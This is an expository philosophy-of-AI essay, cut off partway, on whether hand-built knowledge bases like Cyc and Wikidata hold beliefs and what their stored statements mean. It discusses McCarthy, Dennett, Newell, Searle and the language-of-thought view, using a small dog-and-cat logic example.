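# Whether hand-built knowledge bases in AI systems hold beliefs, and what their stored statements mean

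## What a hand-built knowledge base is, and what it would be for one to hold beliefs

A knowledge base is a store of statements, in a formal or natural language, for programs to use. Software builds some by extracting facts from text. People build others mainly by hand, writing the statements and the links between them. Two well-known hand-built examples are Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, and Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited database that serves Wikipedia and its sister projects. Programs use knowledge bases to answer questions, reason about a client's data or work out what a search is about.

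People who work with these systems easily slip into talking about what the system knows or thinks. Taken literally, this talk raises two questions. The first is about attitude, or whether anything holds a stored statement as true rather than merely containing it. The second is about content, or what the statement is about and so what would make it true. A statement can have content even if whatever stores it has no beliefs. For example, a sentence about Paris in a printed encyclopedia is about Paris, though nobody supposes that the book believes it.

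People have defended six views about whether a knowledge base holds beliefs and what its statements mean. The first is that a system believes whatever it is useful to say it believes. The second is that a belief is a stored sentence that the system uses in the right way. The next three are mainly about meaning. One holds that a statement's meaning consists of its inferential links to other statements, another that meaning requires contact with the world, and another that the meaning is borrowed from the people who built and use the knowledge base. The sixth view is that the believer is the larger system that consults the knowledge base, rather than the knowledge base itself. Some of these views are compatible. For instance, someone could hold that a stored sentence counts as a belief because of how a program uses it, and still think that the sentence has only borrowed meaning.

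### Assertions, rules and a query

An assertion, in the sense that matters here, is one statement stored in a knowledge base, whether or not any system believes it. (The word is slightly unfortunate, since in ordinary English to assert something is to put it forward as true.) A very small knowledge base might hold five of them:

1. Dog(Fido). Fido is a dog.
2. Cat(Tibbles). Tibbles is a cat.
3. ∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x)). Every dog is a mammal.
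4. ∀x (Cat(x) → Mammal(x)). Every cat is a mammal.
5. chases(Fido, Tibbles). Fido chases Tibbles.

Assertions 3 and 4 are rules. Each has an "if" part and a "then" part and applies to any number of individuals. The inference engine is the program that derives further statements from the stored ones.

Suppose a user asks whether Fido is a mammal, written formally as Mammal(Fido). None of the five lines matches this query, so the engine looks for rules whose "then" part would match. Rules 3 and 4 both end in Mammal(x), so both match when x is Fido. Rule 4 requires Cat(Fido), which is neither in the store nor the conclusion of any rule, so that path fails. Rule 3 requires Dog(Fido), which is assertion 1. The engine then derives Mammal(Fido) from "Dog(Fido)" and "if Dog(Fido) then Mammal(Fido)" by modus ponens, the principle that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". It answers yes and can list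 assertions 1 and 3 as its justification. If the user had asked for every mammal, with the query Mammal(x), the same procedure would have returned Fido and Tibbles.

The engine in this example worked backward from the query, but it could also work forward. According to Cyc's *Glossary*, a rule in forward inference fires as soon as its "if" part becomes true, while in backward inference it fires only in response to a query. The user gets the same answer either way, but the contents of the store differ. When somebody enters Dog(Fido), a forward engine adds Mammal(Fido) to the store, while a backward engine may never store it. Counting a system's beliefs by counting its stored sentences would therefore give different totals depending on this setting.

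The query chases(Tibbles, Fido) has no proof. Some systems would answer no, because they make the closed world assumption, which treats whatever they cannot prove as false. Others would leave the question open. The query Cat(Fido) also has no proof, but neither does its denial, because nothing in the five assertions rules out that one animal is both a dog and a cat. A child who knows what dogs are would readily say that Fido is not a cat, but the system cannot prove this unless somebody adds a sixth assertion that no dog is a cat.

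### Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had founded partly in response to Japan's "fifth generation" computer project. His company Cycorp has developed it since January 1995. Cyc was meant to record things that adults know but almost never say, such as that a person who owns something owns its physical parts. Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, written for prospective clients, gives an example of how Cyc uses such knowledge. Clinical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic might ask for patients who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017. Cyc contains a rule that a part, once removed from an object, generally cannot be removed again, so the "and" in the request has to mean "or".

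The assertions are in CycL, a language that began as a way of filling in slots in frames and grew into a formal logic. The first assertion about Fido would be (isa Fido Dog), and the rule about dogs would be (genls Dog Mammal), which places the collection of dogs inside the collection of mammals. In Cycorp's own example, a system can mechanically conclude that Fido is an animal from "Dogs are Mammals", "Mammals are Animals" and "Fido is a Dog". Languages much weaker than CycL can also support this inference. CycL can also express statements about other statements, and statements about what somebody believes, wants or dreads.

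Cyc had about 100,000 terms and a million assertions in 1994, and about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions by 2017. Cycorp's overview, from about 2021, lists about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions. These are large numbers for handwork, but the recent ones all come from Cycorp, and outsiders have little means of checking them. The inference engine is proprietary. The last version of OpenCyc, a free subset, came out in June 2012 with 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, most of which only sorted things into classes. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around March 2017. Cyc's last listed stable release, 6.1, is from November 2017. Cycorp offers Cyc as a commercial reasoning platform for firms and government agencies.

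Several features of Cyc's design bear on belief. Each assertion consists of a sentence with a truth value, a context and a record of its support. The truth value distinguishes statements that hold without exception from those that are true by default. "Dogs have four legs" is true by default, so finding a three-legged dog doesn't overturn it. The support may be a derivation from other assertions, or a note of which user or application entered the statement and when. A truth maintenance system tracks these dependencies, so that if somebody deletes Dog(Fido), the system also removes a stored Mammal(Fido) that depended on it.

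The context is a microtheory, a named group of assertions that share background assumptions and that Cyc treats as true within that group. "Fluorine is a gas" belongs in a microtheory about normal temperatures and pressures. Every assertion belongs to exactly one microtheory. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but the knowledge base as a whole does not. Cycorp presents this as an advantage because the rules of thumb of two experts who disagree can go into separate microtheories, and Cyc can report what each expert would advise and why. When arguments conflict within a context, the engine collects those for and against a conclusion and weighs them. If there are strong arguments on both sides and the matter remains unsettled, the engine accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

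Cyc keeps each assertion in at least two logically equivalent forms, a readable CycL sentence and a data structure suited to fast computation. More than 1,100 specialised modules work on structures of this second kind. For some relations, the engine can compute every consequence in advance and then answer a query in a single step. So it is not obvious which physical item in Cyc is "the" stored sentence that dogs are mammals, and a theory that identifies beliefs with stored sentences has to allow for several copies in different formats.

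### Wikidata

Wikidata has far more entries than Cyc, and they are much simpler. Its basic unit is the item, which stands for one thing and has an identifier, a label, a short description and any number of statements. Different items can share a label. Q303, the singer, and Q610926, an album, are both labelled "Elvis Presley". A statement pairs a property with a value. For example, the item for Barack Obama has the property "child" with the values Malia Obama and Sasha Obama. The assertion Dog(Fido) would become a statement on an item for Fido, with the property "instance of" and the value "dog". An editor can also record that a property has no value or an unknown one, which is different from leaving the property out.

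A copy of Wikipedia's statistics page from June 2026 lists 121,853,363 content pages and about 2.49 billion edits for Wikidata. However, The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, reported in February that about a third of the items had always been metadata for scholarly articles, and that these are now separate from the main graph.

Editors can attach references to a statement and rank it as preferred, normal, or deprecated. Normal is the default, according to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*. When a group of statements gives several values for one property, the "best ranked" statements are those with the highest rank in the group, excluding deprecated ones, as a developer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements*. Ordinary queries return only the best-ranked statements.

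Wikidata editors use the deprecated rank for statements that they think are wrong but want to keep. The standard reasons for deprecation listed on Wikidata's help pages include "incorrect value" and, for a date of death, "person found to be alive". According to the help pages, Wikidata can also carry both values when sources contradict each other, each with its source. If the community reaches a consensus, editors should give the preferred rank to the value it chose.

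*On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, a study of entries for artworks, texts and audio-visual works, examines four ways editors record a claim that is uncertain, outdated or in competition with another. They use ranks, statements that they do not assert, special values for things that do not exist, and qualifiers that describe the nature of a claim or the circumstances of its source.

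This rules out the simplest answer to the question about belief, that a system believes whatever its knowledge base contains. It is more plausible that the system believes only the best-ranked statements. But a rank is a label in a database, and it matters only because the programs that run queries filter on it. A program that copied every statement and ignored the ranks would report some living people as dead. Wikidata also has no counterpart to Cyc's inference engine, so a query or an outside program would have to derive that Fido is a mammal from the statement that he is a dog.

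### Belief, attitude and content

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has when they take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Most beliefs in this sense are more ordinary than a creed or conviction, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Reports of such attitudes have the form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a sentence that expresses a proposition. An example is "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Somebody else might have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as doubt or fear.

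The content of a belief is the proposition believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* states that a belief that a is F is true if and only if a is F. For example, the belief that Fido chases Tibbles is true if Fido chases Tibbles. Its content doesn't include who holds the belief or how firmly they hold it.

Functionalism, a common account of what distinguishes belief from attitudes such as hope and supposition, defines belief by the job it does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides that job into three parts. Evidence typically produces and revises beliefs. Beliefs interact with other mental states, above all by serving as fixed points in reasoning. And they guide action, so a person who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will, other things being equal, walk to the fridge. Cyc's engine does something that at least resembles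 the second part when it reasons from Dog(Fido). The first part is harder to find because somebody typed in the statement that Fido is a dog, and the third because the store contains no desires.

A belief is occurrent while someone is thinking about it and standing when they are not. Most of a person's beliefs are standing at any given moment, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France, so the fact that a knowledge base's statements sit in storage does not rule them out as beliefs. But the sleeper counts as believing because of what they would say, infer and do on waking, and anyone who argues that a knowledge base holds beliefs has to point to something comparable.

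Beliefs can also be tacit. A person who had never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States would deny it at once, and on one account this is because the denial follows easily from things the person already believes. Mammal(Fido) has the same status in a store that works backward from queries, since it is not stored but follows from the stored assertions in one short step. It is unclear how many steps a derivation can take before the system no longer counts as tacitly believing the conclusion. This has some practical importance for Cyc, where Cycorp reports chains of hundreds or thousands of steps.

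The word "belief" can also mean either a stored representation or the state of having that representation stored. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* compares this to the difference between the hot water in a water heater's tank and the heater's state of being ready with hot water. Dog(Fido) on a disk may be a belief in the first sense, but whether anything has a belief in the second sense depends on the system around the disk. The same encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning that water is H2O. The robot might act like a human who believes this, because it retrieves the sentence when asked what water consists of and combines it with other sentences to produce the answer.

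Knowledge bases show the difference between attitude and content unusually well, since they can treat the same sentence in several ways without changing its content. For example, chases(Fido, Tibbles) may be an ordinary assertion. It may belong to a microtheory about a cartoon, in which case Cyc can reason about the plot without accepting anything about real animals. It may be a query, in which case the system doesn't accept anything. Or it may be part of a report of someone else's opinion. CycL has a predicate, `beliefs`, for such reports, and the Cyc glossary illustrates it with a statement that George Washington believes Thomas Jefferson likes John Adams as a friend. An inference engine that concluded from this that Jefferson likes Adams would be making an error.

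### What a symbol means, and why it means that

Logicians have an exact account of what the symbols in the Fido example mean. An interpretation consists of a set of objects and a function I. The function assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate such as Dog, and a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate such as chases. Then:

- Dog(Fido) is true under I exactly when I(Fido) ∈ I(Dog).
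- Rule 3 is true exactly when I(Dog) ⊆ I(Mammal).
- chases(Fido, Tibbles) is true exactly when the pair ⟨I(Fido), I(Tibbles)⟩ ∈ I(chases).

So if assertion 1 and rule 3 are both true, then I(Fido) ∈ I(Mammal), and the derivation of Mammal(Fido) cannot lead from truths to a falsehood. This holds for every interpretation, including the intended one, on which I(Dog) is the set of dogs, and one on which Fido stands for the number 7, Dog for the set of primes and Mammal for the set of whole numbers.

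A dictionary for the knowledge base would settle what the symbols mean by specifying the interpretation I, but it wouldn't explain why I is the right one out of all the interpretations that make the assertions true. Cycorp's glossary is a dictionary of this kind. In it, the constant Dog stands for the collection of all dogs, and each assertion has one intended meaning. Presumably someone has to intend that meaning, in this case Cycorp's staff. Cyc also contains lexical assertions, which link its terms to words, such as the constant Guitar-Electric to the English phrase "electric guitar". This link helps users who read English, but the phrase gets its meaning from English speakers, so the link explains the constant's meaning only by relying on them. The three views about content disagree about whether the interpretation has to depend on people or whether something about the system itself could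 fix it.

### Who or what would do the believing

It is unclear what "Cyc" refers to in the sentence "Cyc believes that dogs are mammals." Cycorp uses the name for a platform with four components: the knowledge base, the inference engines, tools for accessing outside data, and interfaces. The believer might be any of at least four things.

The store alone is the least promising candidate for holding beliefs, because it is a file that cannot derive or answer anything until a program reads it. The store and its engine together are a better candidate, because they can derive Mammal(Fido) from stored statements, withdraw it when a premise is removed, and draw no conclusion when the opposing arguments are equally strong. A larger system may do more. A search engine uses a knowledge base to recognise what a query is about and then select what to display, and a language model with retrieval has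 a program that fetches stored statements and places them in the model's input. It can be unclear where such a system ends. Cyc, for example, does not store share prices, because they go out of date, and queries an outside database instead. If Cyc believes anything about today's price of a stock, that belief depends partly on a database that belongs to someone else.

The fourth candidate is the people who entered the statements. Cyc records who entered what, so one can often name them. Wikidata is harder because its editors settle disputes by consensus, and an editor may add a well-sourced statement while privately doubting it. Perhaps the community believes the statements it gives preferred rank, in whatever sense a group believes things, or perhaps the best description is that the editors recorded what the sources claimed.

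AI researchers use the word "belief" freely and seldom discuss what having one involves. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, which drew on workshops across the field, write that "Knowledge bases express beliefs about the world" in a form that machines can process. This could mean that the systems have beliefs, but it could equally mean that they express other people's beliefs, as a letter expresses its writer's without having any of its own. Cycorp goes further, saying that Cyc weighs arguments for and against a conclusion to decide "what to believe in that context". Here "believe" refers to a step inside the system that fixes the truth value on which later inferences depend. An engineer could call that step "accept" or "mark as true" without changing how the program runs.

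Calling a stored statement a "belief" is a reasonable convenience, since "stored statement that the engine currently treats as true" is too long to keep repeating. The usage is weak evidence about minds, because engineers would have the same reason to adopt it whether or not the machine believed anything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that much of the classic philosophical literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that identify belief with dispositions to behave, or else in a merely parasitic sense. The theories disagree about Cyc for the same reason, and would still disagree if Cycorp removed the word "belief" from its documents.

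## The view that a system believes whatever it is useful to say it believes

When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal, the customer may say that the machine thinks the account is nearly empty because it doesn't yet know about this morning's deposit. This is a short and fairly accurate description of the fault. The machine acts on the bank's records, which don't yet include the deposit, and the problem will go away once they do. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, used this example in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article about when people are "right or almost right" to talk this way.

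In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. The slogan that a system believes whatever it is useful to say it believes confuses legitimacy with usefulness. McCarthy thought that a household thermostat had beliefs, for example, although saying so was of very little use to anyone.

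An engineer with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does by simulation, without mentioning belief. McCarthy replied that this is often no help in practice, because the engineer usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and the simulation may be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also support general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish. It helps with debugging too, since an engineer can identify a false belief before looking for the code that produced it. These reasons would hold even if the machine had no inner life, because they all concern, as McCarthy acknowledged, the limits of what people can find out.

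### A definition that judges whole sets of beliefs

McCarthy writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a single machine of known design, someone could define B by hand. With the five assertions about Fido and Tibbles, for instance, the definition could be that B(s, p) is true whenever the store contains p in state s. A general definition would have to work for any machine in any world, and McCarthy thought nobody could give one.

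He therefore moved up a level. Instead of defining belief directly, he proposed a test β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a "good" notion of belief for machine M in world W. This is a second-order definition, meaning that it applies to predicates such as B rather than to individual machines or sentences. A good B ascribes the beliefs that we would expect the machine to have, and these may be false, as the cash machine's is. The machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good B agrees that it does:

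∀B (β(W, M, B) → B(s, p)).

Suppose that two predicates for the Fido system are both reasonably good. Both ascribe the belief that Fido is a mammal, but only one ascribes the belief that some mammal chases a cat. Then only the first belief counts. (The formula needs at least one good B, because otherwise every sentence would pass. McCarthy noted that his definition can't guarantee that there is one.)

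The person ascribing beliefs to a machine can express them as sentences p in whatever language is convenient, and the machine need not contain those sentences. McCarthy wanted to discuss the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems without supposing that any of them uses English or formal logic.

He listed seven criteria for a good B:

1. **Obvious consequences.** The set of beliefs should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. A system that believes Fido is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should also believe that Fido is a mammal.
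2. **Reasonable change.** New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive as observations or as messages in some language. The set shouldn't change too fast.
3. **Consistency.** The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy accepted that both people and machines will sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, and asked for areas of consistency within the whole.
4. **Pursuit of goals.** Some beliefs may have the form "It would be good if ...". The machine should then do, more or less, what it believes will achieve these goals. The more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
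5. **Sincere communication.** If the machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
6. **Beliefs about itself.** Sometimes a good B will include beliefs such as that the machine doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
7. **Economy.** Of two predicates that explain the machine's behaviour and internal changes equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. A predicate that fits a whole family of machines is also better than one that fits a single machine.

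The first and last criteria work against each other, since one adds beliefs and the other removes them. McCarthy admitted that the list was vague and expected it to stay somewhat vague. He thought this would do little harm because two very different sets of beliefs probably won't meet the criteria equally well for systems of practical interest. If they did, he argued, we would keep running into ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe. This argument is reasonable for people, because an ascription has to fit the many things they do and say, but it is less reassuring for a machine that does very little. McCarthy himself compared the problem to a cryptogram, for which people almost never find two solutions unless the message is very short.

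### The thermostat

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. Its state determines which belief it has.

This ascription meets the criteria fairly well, since the beliefs come from observation, don't contradict one another, and lead to action that serves the goal. The thermostat does no reasoning, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs, whether the heating is on, or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy also denied that it needs to understand the concept "too cold". The parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" belong to our language and correspond to nothing in the device. The symbol Dog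 in the Fido example differs because it occurs in several assertions, which the engine can combine.

McCarthy also considered a slightly richer ascription, which gives the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. The richer one would suit someone investigating a faulty thermometer, but McCarthy didn't think either was clearly better, so even a thermostat has two reasonable candidates for B.

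An ascription of this kind can be wrong. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both ascriptions were proper hypotheses about where the fault lay, but a valve had stuck, and the plumber's visit refuted them.

### A copy, a question-answerer and an agent

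If the five assertions about Fido and Tibbles are in a file that no program ever reads, the file doesn't change or do anything. A predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it leaves nothing unexplained, so that is the predicate to choose by the criterion of economy. McCarthy pointed out that the same criterion ensures that unchanging stones are ascribed no beliefs. The size of the file makes no difference, so a complete copy of Cyc or Wikidata on an unused disk has no beliefs by this criterion either.

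One of McCarthy's remarks fits awkwardly with this view. He wrote that a program that plans trips will have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, and will also have to deal with the information in books, "perhaps by ascribing to them a passive form of knowledge". He didn't develop the idea, and a book behaves no more than a stone does. He was probably thinking of what the planner needs. It has to keep track of where it can find out when the train leaves. Since a timetable, unlike a stone, can be read, "the timetable knows" is one way to record this.

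With an inference engine attached, the Fido store can answer questions, so there is now some behaviour to explain. It answers yes to Mammal(Fido), so by the criterion of sincere communication it believes that Fido is a mammal, whether or not the store contains that sentence. A forward engine and a backward engine therefore have the same belief although they store different things, which removes the problem of beliefs that vary with a software setting. Wikidata's deprecated statements aren't a problem either, because ordinary queries don't return them and so give no reason to ascribe them as beliefs. Cyc is slightly harder to handle, because two of its microtheories can contradict each other and B(s, p) has no place for a context. One could treat the context as part of p, so that Cyc believes "according to the first expert, q" rather than q itself. That avoids the contradiction but leaves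 open what Cyc believes on its own account.

There is much less evidence for applying the criterion about goals, since the system's only actions are its answers. A rival ascription explains every answer just as well. On this ascription, the system has no beliefs about dogs, only beliefs about its records, such as that "Fido is a dog" is on file, and its goal is to report what is on file and what follows from it. In this respect, a question-answering system looks a lot like one of McCarthy's very short cryptograms, which can have more than one solution. A defender of the first ascription can say that the system's answers are assertions about Fido and should count as sincere, but whether they are about Fido or about the file is the point in dispute. If both predicates are reasonably good, then under McCarthy's rule that all good predicates must agree, the system has neither set of beliefs.

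The philosopher David Chalmers raises a similar problem for language models in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observes that these models act mainly by producing words, and finds it tricky to say whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

McCarthy's best case was a program he first proposed in 1959. It stores information as sentences, decides what to do by drawing inferences from them, and does whatever it concludes will advance its goals. McCarthy imagined that such a program might also receive pictures from a television camera, as an array of 512 by 512 points with three colour intensities each. It could derive a list of regions from this array, and a list of physical objects from the regions. These structures would be subordinate to the sentences, in that some sentences would specify what the structures represented. New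 sentences would come from inference, computations on the observations, and messages.

Every criterion can now be applied. If the program steps aside when it derives that Fido is running toward it, a belief about Fido explains why it moved. A belief that its files contain a certain sentence would not explain the movement unless the program also had some strange goal concerning its files.

### When stored sentences and ascribed beliefs come apart

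The definition doesn't mention storage, so the beliefs it picks out may not match the sentences in memory, as McCarthy recognized. He hoped that, for his 1959 program, a B that ascribed belief in the sentences explicitly built in would satisfy the definition, and wrote that he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied it as well or better.

A system's stored sentences may not match its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot stores the sentence "The bridge is open" but always takes the tunnel, because a forgotten table gives the bridge a very high penalty in route planning. Its behaviour suggests that it believes the bridge is closed. If it also answers questions, it will say that the bridge is open, and two of the criteria then conflict. An engineer would call this a bug and fix the table. A more serious mismatch would run through the whole store, so that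 the sentences had no effect and something else produced the behaviour. McCarthy regarded this as a possible failure of his definition. It could equally show that the program's designers were wrong about what produced its behaviour.

The reverse mismatch, in which it is useful to say a system believes something that it doesn't explicitly represent, is more common. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) begins with it. The designer of a chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contains many levels of explicit representation, but none of them includes anything that means "I should get my queen out early" or something similar. The habit could easily be a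 side effect of how the program scores positions.

Knowledge bases, if they have beliefs at all, also have some that are not stored as statements. When a system that makes the closed world assumption denies that Tibbles chases Fido because it can't derive this from its records, it is natural to say that it thinks its records are complete. Attributing that belief to the system predicts its mistakes very well, even though the store contains no assertion that the records are complete.

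McCarthy might not have attributed the belief about the queen to the rival program. Commenting on Dennett's earlier chess examples, he objected that chess programs have more limited minds than Dennett seemed to suppose. He said their beliefs are almost always about particular positions, and they believe almost no general propositions about chess, which explains many of their weaknesses. On this account, the rival program would believe in many individual positions that a queen move is best, but would have no belief about queens in general. McCarthy also distinguished believing a law of logic from using it. Many programs use modus ponens, but to believe it, a program would need a language in which it could express sentences about sentences and reason about its own ability to use new facts. By the same reasoning, a closed-world system acts as if its records were complete without believing that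 they are.

The drawback of this reply is that if a belief has to be something the program can express, the definition is no longer neutral about what the machine contains and moves toward the view that a belief is a stored sentence. If a belief doesn't have to be expressible, there is a good case for attributing the general belief about the queen to the program, since the attribution is simple and predicts how the program plays.

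### Dennett's stance and Newell's level

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Predictions from the physical stance use the computer's physical state and the laws of physics. Predictions from the design stance use how the machine and its program are supposed to work. Taking the intentional stance means treating the computer as a rational agent with certain information and the goal of winning, and working out what such an agent would do. Only the intentional stance is practical during a game against a good program. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance reliably and in enough detail to be worth the trouble. McCarthy's view is close to this, as he said himself, but he wanted criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines, while Dennett was defending the general practice.

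The intentional stance is no help with a knowledge base that has no inference engine, because there is no behavior to predict. With an engine, one can predict that the system will give the answers that follow from what people have told it. For a simple knowledge base, the design stance predicts these answers just as well by tracing the rules. Hardly anyone could trace the rules in one as large as Cyc's, so a user who wants to know what Cyc is likely to conclude about a patient's surgery would do better to ask what a sensible agent with the same information would conclude.

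The computer scientist Allen Newell put forward a related idea in the early 1980s. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electrical circuits through logic to the symbols that programs manipulate. Newell, in *Knowledge Level*, proposed that there is another level immediately above the symbols. A system at this level is an agent with a body that can act, a set of goals, and a body of knowledge. One law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell then defined knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to an agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. (He used "knowledge" where philosophers would say "belief", since AI researchers assume that any of it may be wrong.)

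It follows that only something with goals can have knowledge, and Newell wrote that it was unclear in what sense systems to which the principle doesn't apply could have knowledge. A static collection of symbols isn't enough, he argued, because knowledge requires "both processes and data structures". When designers call a table a store of knowledge, they assume that some process could use it to select actions, even if nobody has written that process yet. His formula for a representation was knowledge plus access. So a hand-built store can be part of what gives an agent its knowledge, but it has none by itself. Newell recognised that engineers often describe a single component, such as a memory, as if it had knowledge. He thought this was useful in design, provided that a description of the symbols and processes eventually replaces it.

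The theory also gives a definite meaning to the claim that a system doesn't know something. Newell's example is a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. This means that the program's present processes could never produce the right move from its present data. Similarly, the Fido system doesn't know that Fido is not a cat, because it can't infer this from its five assertions.

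McCarthy requires a believer to believe only the sufficiently obvious consequences of its beliefs, whereas Newell holds that an agent that knows a set of logical statements knows everything that follows from them. Newell knew that this is false of people, who can learn the axioms of a mathematical theory without knowing all its theorems. He defended the knowledge level as an approximation, often a poor one, which a description of the actual processing has to correct. The approximation fails for Cyc because every statement follows from a contradiction, and Cyc's knowledge base as a whole does not have to be consistent. Applied to the whole knowledge base, Newell's rule could therefore imply that Cyc knows every statement, including false ones. The rule gives sensible results only within one consistent microtheory at a time.

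Dennett and Newell also disagreed about whether these levels are real. In Dennett's original account, something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. Newell objected that this makes the levels depend on the observer. He thought that computer levels exist as much as anything does, and that the knowledge level was a scientific hypothesis that might be wrong. His evidence was mostly that AI researchers already described systems at this level and found it worked. That evidence supports the usefulness of the level, but Dennett could accept all of it without agreeing that the level is real in Newell's sense.

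### Whether this makes belief too cheap

One objection is that if thermostats have beliefs, saying that Cyc has them tells us very little. The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, made this objection to McCarthy in 1980. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He added that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that it makes no sense to ask which of these a thermostat's beliefs are.

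Searle's objection is persuasive about thermostats because almost everyone already agrees that they have no beliefs. It helps less with knowledge bases, because people's intuitions about them differ and the theory was supposed to settle whether they have beliefs. Cyc's default truths and unsettled arguments also give it a little of the variety that Searle expects of beliefs, though nothing in it corresponds to nervousness.

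Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, a review of a book on minds and machines by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, suggests that McCarthy was perhaps half joking when he ascribed beliefs to thermostats. McCarthy called the example partly a provocation to people who regard such talk as sloppy thinking, but he maintained that the ascription was legitimate. He ascribed mental qualities one at a time and declined to answer objections that a system can't have beliefs "unless it also does X", so a thermostat could have beliefs without feelings or understanding. He also denied that complexity alone gives a system beliefs, noting that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars even though they are more complicated than thermostats.

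Searle had another argument that would undermine McCarthy's criteria if it worked. He claimed that a large enough wall runs any program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules will match the program's formal structure. If that were so, somebody could find any set of beliefs in a wall. Akman reports McDermott's answer that a proper decoding of a machine's states has to be continuous, meaning that small disturbances to the state make little difference to the output. Anyone who claims that the wall is running a program has to show that their decoding meets this requirement. McCarthy's criteria also count against ascribing beliefs to a wall, because beliefs would not help explain anything it does and it is more economical to ascribe none.

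Chalmers suggests that researchers avoid the dispute by working with "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A thermostat may not believe anything in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that arguments about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal. He leaves open, as a separate question, whether AI systems have genuine mental states.

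This is a sensible policy for an engineer, who can say that Cyc represents dogs as mammals without taking a position on machine minds. It also concedes a good deal to Searle, who was asking about genuine belief, and it puts Cyc and the thermostat in the same broad class. They differ in how much each ascription explains. The thermostat's three beliefs cover one variable and one switch. The beliefs of McCarthy's reasoning program would combine with one another, still hold when its goals changed, and explain actions that nobody had planned. A question-answering system falls between the two, because its many sentences combine freely but it uses them for almost nothing except answering questions.

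None of these replies explains how the states in question come to be about anything. Akman asks how the thermostat's belief acquires the content that it's chilly. In McCarthy's account, the person ascribing the belief chooses the sentence. Newell acknowledges that the knowledge level assumes aboutness without explaining it, and he leaves the explanation to the symbols and the mechanisms beneath them. This is why the rival ascription to the Fido system, with its beliefs about files instead of dogs, is so hard to dismiss. When there is nothing to explain but the system's answers, we can't choose between the two ascriptions just by considering which explains those answers best.

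## The view that a belief is a stored sentence used in the right way

McCarthy's definition lets an observer choose the sentences that express a machine's beliefs. On another view, a machine believes that Fido is a dog if it contains a sentence with that meaning and uses it the way people use what they believe, whether or not anyone finds it useful to attribute that belief to it. This view offers the strongest case that a knowledge base could literally contain beliefs. Cyc clearly contains sentences, because Cycorp's staff typed them in, whereas it is disputed whether people have sentences in their heads.

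### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was one of the most prominent defenders of that hypothesis. He held that people think in a language of thought, an innate code that is the same for the whole species and is not English or any other spoken language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea with a spreadsheet. When somebody types 4 into cell A1, the computer produces a sentence in machine language that means A1 has the value 4. If the sheet has a rule that column B is twice column A, the computer then produces another sentence that means B1 has the value 8, and displays an 8 on the screen. Fodor thought human cognition works in broadly this way.

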